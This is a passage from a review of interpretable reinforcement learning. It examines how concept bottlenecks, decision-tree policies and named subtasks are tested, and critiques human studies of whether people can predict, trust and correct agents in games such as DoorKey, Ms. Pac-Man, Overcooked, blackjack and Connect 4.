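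The same method failed in the Atari game Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle. The agent's reward per life fell from 15.1 to 0.3, the level of random play. Pravetz attributes the failure to the grouping, which left out how the ball was moving and so gave the same number to positions that called for opposite moves. Giving a policy only one of 64 numbers limits how much hidden information it can receive, but may also leave out information the task needs.

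### Testing the name separately

To check a concept's name, researchers need to change the world as well as the concept's value. A value that means "the door is open" should change when somebody opens or shuts the door and stay the same when they move anything else. In the invented case, moving the key from left to right while the door stays open would change the value from 0.93 to 0.97, showing that the value also carries the key's position. Changing the value from 0.93 to 0.97 without moving the key would then make the agent turn right instead of left, confirming that the policy uses that information.

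Researchers who work with photographs can rarely change one property without changing others, so they rely on indirect tests. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), for example, shuffles the concepts and checks whether accuracy falls to chance, as it should if the predictions depend on what the concepts mean. An older design failed this test because its final layer could identify the type of object from unrounded concept values. Agents trained in simulators are easier to test directly, since a program can move a key or repaint a door thousands of times. With a physical robot, people have to rearrange the room by hand and can try only the changes they think of.

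## Whether people understand and correct these agents

An accurate label can still be useless to someone who doesn't have time to read it, misjudges how the agent will respond to it, or sees that something is wrong but doesn't know which value to change. Only experiments with people can show how often this happens.

### What a study can measure

The most direct test is to show someone a state and ask them to predict what the agent will do. Sometimes the person can look at the policy while answering. For example, someone reading the two-comparison tree for DoorKey can work out that the agent will open the door when the door is shut and the key's column is 0. This tests simulatability, but a person can trace a rule correctly without knowing why it makes sense. In other studies, the person has only watched the agent or read explanations of it and must predict what it will do in a new situation,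 which requires some grasp of how the agent behaves.

Researchers often record how quickly people answer as well as whether they answer correctly, because a supervisor who needs a minute to trace each decision can't keep up with an agent that makes several per second.

Correcting an agent is harder than predicting it. The person has to notice a wrong value, know the right one and enter it in time, and the agent then has to act better. Ye and colleagues' simulated corrections restored true values automatically, so they did not test whether people could do their part. Joint performance, or how well a person and an agent do together, is closest to what matters in use. But a pair can score well because the agent is good, even if the person doesn't understand it.

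Researchers measure trust by asking people to rate it or by counting how often they follow the agent's advice. Trust is useful only when it matches the agent's reliability. If an agent is right 70% of the time and a person follows it 90% of the time, the person accepts a wrong decision at least 20% of the time. A rating also doesn't show why people trust the agent. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes this point about an earlier experiment on human-robot teams, where it was unclear whether people trusted the system more because they understood it.

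People's opinions of an agent can change without any change in how well they understand it. In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies Through Simulatable Machine Learning*, Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2022) showed some people a video of a simulated car reaching the finish line and others a video of it crashing. The same policy drove the car in both videos. People who saw the car succeed had a significantly better attitude towards the system, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted the car's actions.

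### Tracing a policy by hand

In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) ran an early tracing test with 15 people. Each person received three policies for balancing a pole on a cart: a decision tree, a decision list (a single chain of if-then rules) and a small neural network. The participants worked out what each policy would do in five states, then rated how interpretable and usable it was. They rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network, and finished significantly faster with them.

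Silva and colleagues had simplified the network's weights so that people could do the arithmetic. When people saw the full network afterwards, they consistently said they would have given up, so the advantage of trees and lists over an ordinary network is probably larger than the study measured. However, the researchers report ratings and times but not how many answers were correct, so the results don't show that people traced the policies accurately. The task is also very small, with only four numbers in its state.

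In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) tried a similar test with Ms. Pac-Man. Their method compresses each game image into 16 numbers and distils the agent's policy into a decision tree that uses those numbers. They showed 50 people the tree and four game states, and asked which action the tree would choose in each state. They recorded answers, response times and a trust rating from 1 to 5, and concluded that the method preserves human comprehension and trust.

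The evidence for this conclusion is weak. An appendix charts the answers, times and ratings without a statistical test. People saw one tree and no other policy, so even perfect answers couldn't show that the tree was easier to follow than an alternative.

The 16 numbers also have no names. One question gave feature 2 as 6,187.522, feature 4 as 765.015 and feature 12 as 6,892.513. These features fit a tree in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, an earlier study by two of the same researchers. That tree checks, in order, whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, feature 4 is at most 2,304.729 and feature 2 is at most 6,694.608. All three are, so the answer is action 7. People can answer correctly by comparing numbers, without learning whether Ms. Pac-Man is collecting a pellet or fleeing a ghost.

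It is also unclear which tree people traced. The tree printed in *ReShap* begins with feature 13, which none of the four questions mentions, so the questions may be about the older tree. The SILVER study used the same design with 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, but it also had only one tree and no comparison, so it adds little evidence.

The trees printed in *ReShap* stop after three comparisons, but Qian and colleagues measured performance with the full trees. Even if people can follow the short trees, they may not be able to follow the full trees that play well.

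### When the favourite explanation is the less useful one

Tambwekar and colleagues tested whether people could predict what the simulated car would do on a three-lane motorway. They recruited 231 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person watched short clips and predicted the car's next actions in four situations, first without an explanation and then with one. The explanation was a decision tree, a description in ordinary text, a simplified and indented version of the text, or a program.

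People also rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers then calculated how much the explanation had helped:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{n=1}^{4} c_{2n}\,\delta_{2n} - \sum_{n=1}^{4} c_{1n}\,\delta_{1n}$$

Here $c_{1n}$ and $c_{2n}$ are the person's confidence in answer $n$ before and after the explanation, on a scale from 0.2 to 1, and $\delta$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. Someone who was always fully confident and went from two correct answers to three would score $2 - 0 = 2$.

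In a statistical model that adjusted for people's backgrounds, the tree improved this score by 2.5 points more than the simplified text did, and the program improved it by 1.4 points more. People with the tree also answered about one more of four questions correctly than people with either kind of text. Yet people rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree or the program, so a designer who relied on these ratings would have chosen the format that led to worse predictions overall.

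The best format also depended on the reader. People with little computing experience predicted what the car would do better from the simplified text than from the tree or the program. One person said that the program only made them doubt their first answer.

This study is better evidence for trees than the tracing studies because it compares several formats and counts correct predictions. But the car's tree came from a collection of human-written driving policies with at most four levels. The study doesn't show that people could predict a tree produced by reinforcement learning, which might contain strategies no person would think of.

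*Distal Explanations* examines which information helps people anticipate what an agent will do. In a first study, 30 people watched agents play StarCraft II and explained the agents' behaviour in their own words. Most of the 240 explanations referred to a future action that depended on the current one. The researchers therefore designed explanations that name this later action. For example, an explanation might say that the agent trains marines so that it can attack. One network predicts the later action, and a distilled decision tree helps give the reasons.

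A second study tested 90 people on three scenarios built in StarCraft II. Each person received no explanation in one scenario, a causal explanation in another, and an explanation that named the later action in the third. In two scenarios they predicted the agent's next action, and in the other they chose their own action to help it. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reports better results with explanations that named the later action than with causal explanations or none. These explanations also selected their reasons differently from the causal ones, so naming the later action may not account for the whole improvement.

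### A teammate that announces its subtask

Named high-level actions seem well suited to teamwork, because an agent can tell its partner what it is doing. *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested this in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two players prepare soup in a shared kitchen. The paper's two-level agent chooses among twelve subtasks, such as "pick up onion from dispenser", and can switch to another at every time step.

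In a pilot test with eight students, constant announcements were overwhelming. They were also confusing, because the upper level often switched subtasks even when the agent's behaviour was steady. In the main study, the agent therefore announced its subtask at most once every six seconds, and only at certain moments, such as when the person was in its way or it had started something new.

The study divided 38 people into three groups. Each person played four 80-second games and then answered questions about the agent, including how strong a bond they felt with it as a working partner.

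| Announcements | People | Average score | Improvement per game | Bond with the agent (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 125 | 4.6 | 4.65 |
| Text | 14 | 113 | 8.0 | 4.26 |
| Speech | 10 | 116 | 11.2 | 3.23 |

People who heard the announcements felt a significantly weaker bond with the agent than people in either of the other groups. The differences in score and improvement could be due to chance, and the study was large enough to detect only large effects reliably. Text messages had no significant effect on the bond, but several people who received them didn't notice them until late in the experiment.

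Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that speech sounds like a commitment, which this agent can't keep because it may choose another subtask a moment later. One person in the text group noticed that the agent kept announcing one action and then doing another, and began to watch its behaviour instead of relying on its messages. Their explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it directly. Each person's browser supplied its own synthetic voice, and a poor voice could also have weakened the bond.

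A teammate can thus understand a true announcement and still not know what the agent will do next. To divide up the work, a person needs to know what the agent will do for the next several seconds. Fernandes and Sardinha propose that the agent commit to a subtask for longer and include a model of its human partner. Longer commitments would make its announcements more reliable but could make it slower to adapt. For example, an agent that has to finish putting an onion in the pot may keep waiting behind a partner who is blocking the way.

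Two earlier studies that Fernandes and Sardinha describe help explain the lack of a clear benefit. Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a separate network to predict an agent's upcoming moves in the same game. Showing people these predictions improved coordination, although the agent was unreadable. In Paleja and colleagues (2021), people worked with an agent in the building game Minecraft. Beginners did better when they could see the agent's current status, but a full decision tree didn't help them, and experienced players did worse with explanations. People still tended to rate the explainable agents more highly. Most of Fernandes and Sardinha's participants were experienced players, with an average self-rated familiarity with video games of 8.1 out of 10, so beginners might have gained more from the announcements.

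### Giving people the power to correct concepts

In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) tested human corrections to a concept bottleneck model by giving people sliders to change its predicted concepts. The model updated its answer whenever someone moved a slider.

In one experiment, 12 people with expertise in dermatology each judged ten images of skin conditions. In the other, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack, a card game in which players try to get close to 21 without going over. The blackjack model suggested moves, and its concepts included the total of the player's cards and the dealer's first card. Some groups saw only the suggestions, some also saw the concepts, and others could also change the concepts. Half the groups had a less accurate model trained on cards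 with different designs for aces and sevens.

Each skin image required one decision, while a game of blackjack could take up to seven moves. The blackjack task was therefore sequential, but its model was a classifier trained on the recommended moves, not a policy trained with rewards.

Blackjack players chose the right move more often when they saw the concepts than when they saw only the suggestion. If the concepts had no effect, the probability of a difference at least this large would be 0.042 (the p-value). This is just below the usual threshold of 0.05 and comes from one of several one-sided tests, so the evidence is encouraging but weak.

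Letting people change concepts brought no statistically significant gain in accuracy. For blackjack, the p-value was 0.27 or 0.195, depending on the comparison group. In the skin experiment, people who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't.

One reason is that many of the changes weren't attempts to fix a mistake. Furby and colleagues classified 160 of the 243 changes in blackjack as adjustments, meaning that the person moved the same slider more than once or chose an intermediate value. People often do this to see how the model responds. Only 29 of the 243 changes altered the suggested move, and only 14 of the 93 changes in the skin experiment altered the diagnosis.

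People also corrected concepts that mattered little to the model. Their changes often made the concept values more accurate but not the model's answers. Unlike the computer in Ye and colleagues' simulated test, a person doesn't know which corrections would help most and may choose the concepts that would matter to a human expert. Corrections worked best with the less accurate blackjack model, where they raised its accuracy or left it unchanged.

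Another weakness of these comparisons is that people chose whether to use the sliders. Only 23 of the 52 blackjack players who had sliders used them, and those 23 may have differed from the rest in skill or interest. A fairer test would compare everyone who had sliders with a similar group who had none.

When blackjack players changed concepts, they agreed with the model's first suggestion 76.7% of the time and with its final one 83.3% of the time. Furby and colleagues see a risk of over-trust because agreement rose without a significant gain in accuracy. But some players may have adjusted the sliders until the model suggested the move they already wanted to make.

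In the skin experiment, people agreed with the model's diagnosis for 82% of the 88 images where they left the concepts unchanged, although the model was right for only 70% of the images in the study. They agreed with its first diagnosis for 66% of the 32 images where they used the sliders to change a concept. Furby and colleagues conclude that using the sliders helped people trust the model to the right degree. But people may have used them mainly when they already doubted the diagnosis. The experiment can't show whether the model helped people, because nobody judged the images without it.

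### Explanations that teach people to play

Das, Chernova and Kim (2023), in *State2Explanation*, found a clearer benefit from concepts, but on a different measure, how much each person's own play improved. People played three games, watched a trained agent play with or without explanations, and then played three more.

Each explanation linked an action to a concept that mattered for winning, such as blocking an opponent's win in Connect 4, where players try to line up four pieces. A separate model selected the concepts that matched each move, and a template turned them into a sentence. The explanations therefore described the agent's behaviour using concepts that the agent itself did not have to use when choosing its moves.

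Das and colleagues divided 75 people into five groups for a Connect 4 study. People who received concept explanations improved significantly more than people who received no information, were told only the agent's next move, or were told that move and the values of all possible moves. The comparison with values suggests that people can see which action scores higher without learning why. The model selected the wrong explanation about 14% of the time, but people learned about as well from its explanations as from ones based on the correct concepts.

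The researchers tested 105 people in seven groups on the moon-landing task Lunar Lander. People given concept-based explanations improved significantly more than those given none only when the system both left out less urgent concepts and combined repeated actions. Actions in this task follow one another so quickly that the same concepts, such as reducing speed, apply at nearly every step. With repeated actions combined, people might read that the agent will alternate between its left and right engines for the next four steps to reduce its tilt. For fast tasks, readable states may therefore need some of the grouping over time that high-level actions provide.

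Like the blackjack experiment, this study suggests that concepts can help people make better decisions. It doesn't show that people understood the agent, since they could learn from good advice without being able to predict what the agent would do. The measure of improvement also favours the concept explanations. Das and colleagues scored people with the reward functions they had used to train agents, which give points for the same things the explanations describe. A Connect 4 player could therefore earn a better score by blocking more often, without winning more games.

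### Claims that still rest on the form of the model

Studies with people best support the narrow claim that they can use a small decision tree to work out or predict what a policy will do. The argument that people can understand larger policies rests mainly on the form of those policies. Kohler and colleagues used running time and file size in place of tests with human readers, and nobody has shown that people who can use a tree with ten nodes can also use one with hundreds. Reading a tree did reveal the shortcuts in Pong and DistShift, but only to researchers who knew the method and the game well.

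There is even less evidence that people understand symbols derived from skills, since neither Konidaris and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues tested theirs on independent readers. Logs of named actions, such as the one Lyu and colleagues produced for Montezuma's Revenge, are easy to read, but Fernandes and Sardinha's results show why that isn't enough to conclude that people can predict what the agent will do.

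The largest gap is that none of these experiments had a person correct the concepts of an agent trained by reward as it acted. Researchers could test this by giving a DoorKey agent occasional false readings of the door and randomly assigning people to supervise it with or without the ability to change the readings. They would need to record how often people noticed a false reading, how often they changed a correct one by mistake, and whether the agent reached the goal more often when people could change the readings.
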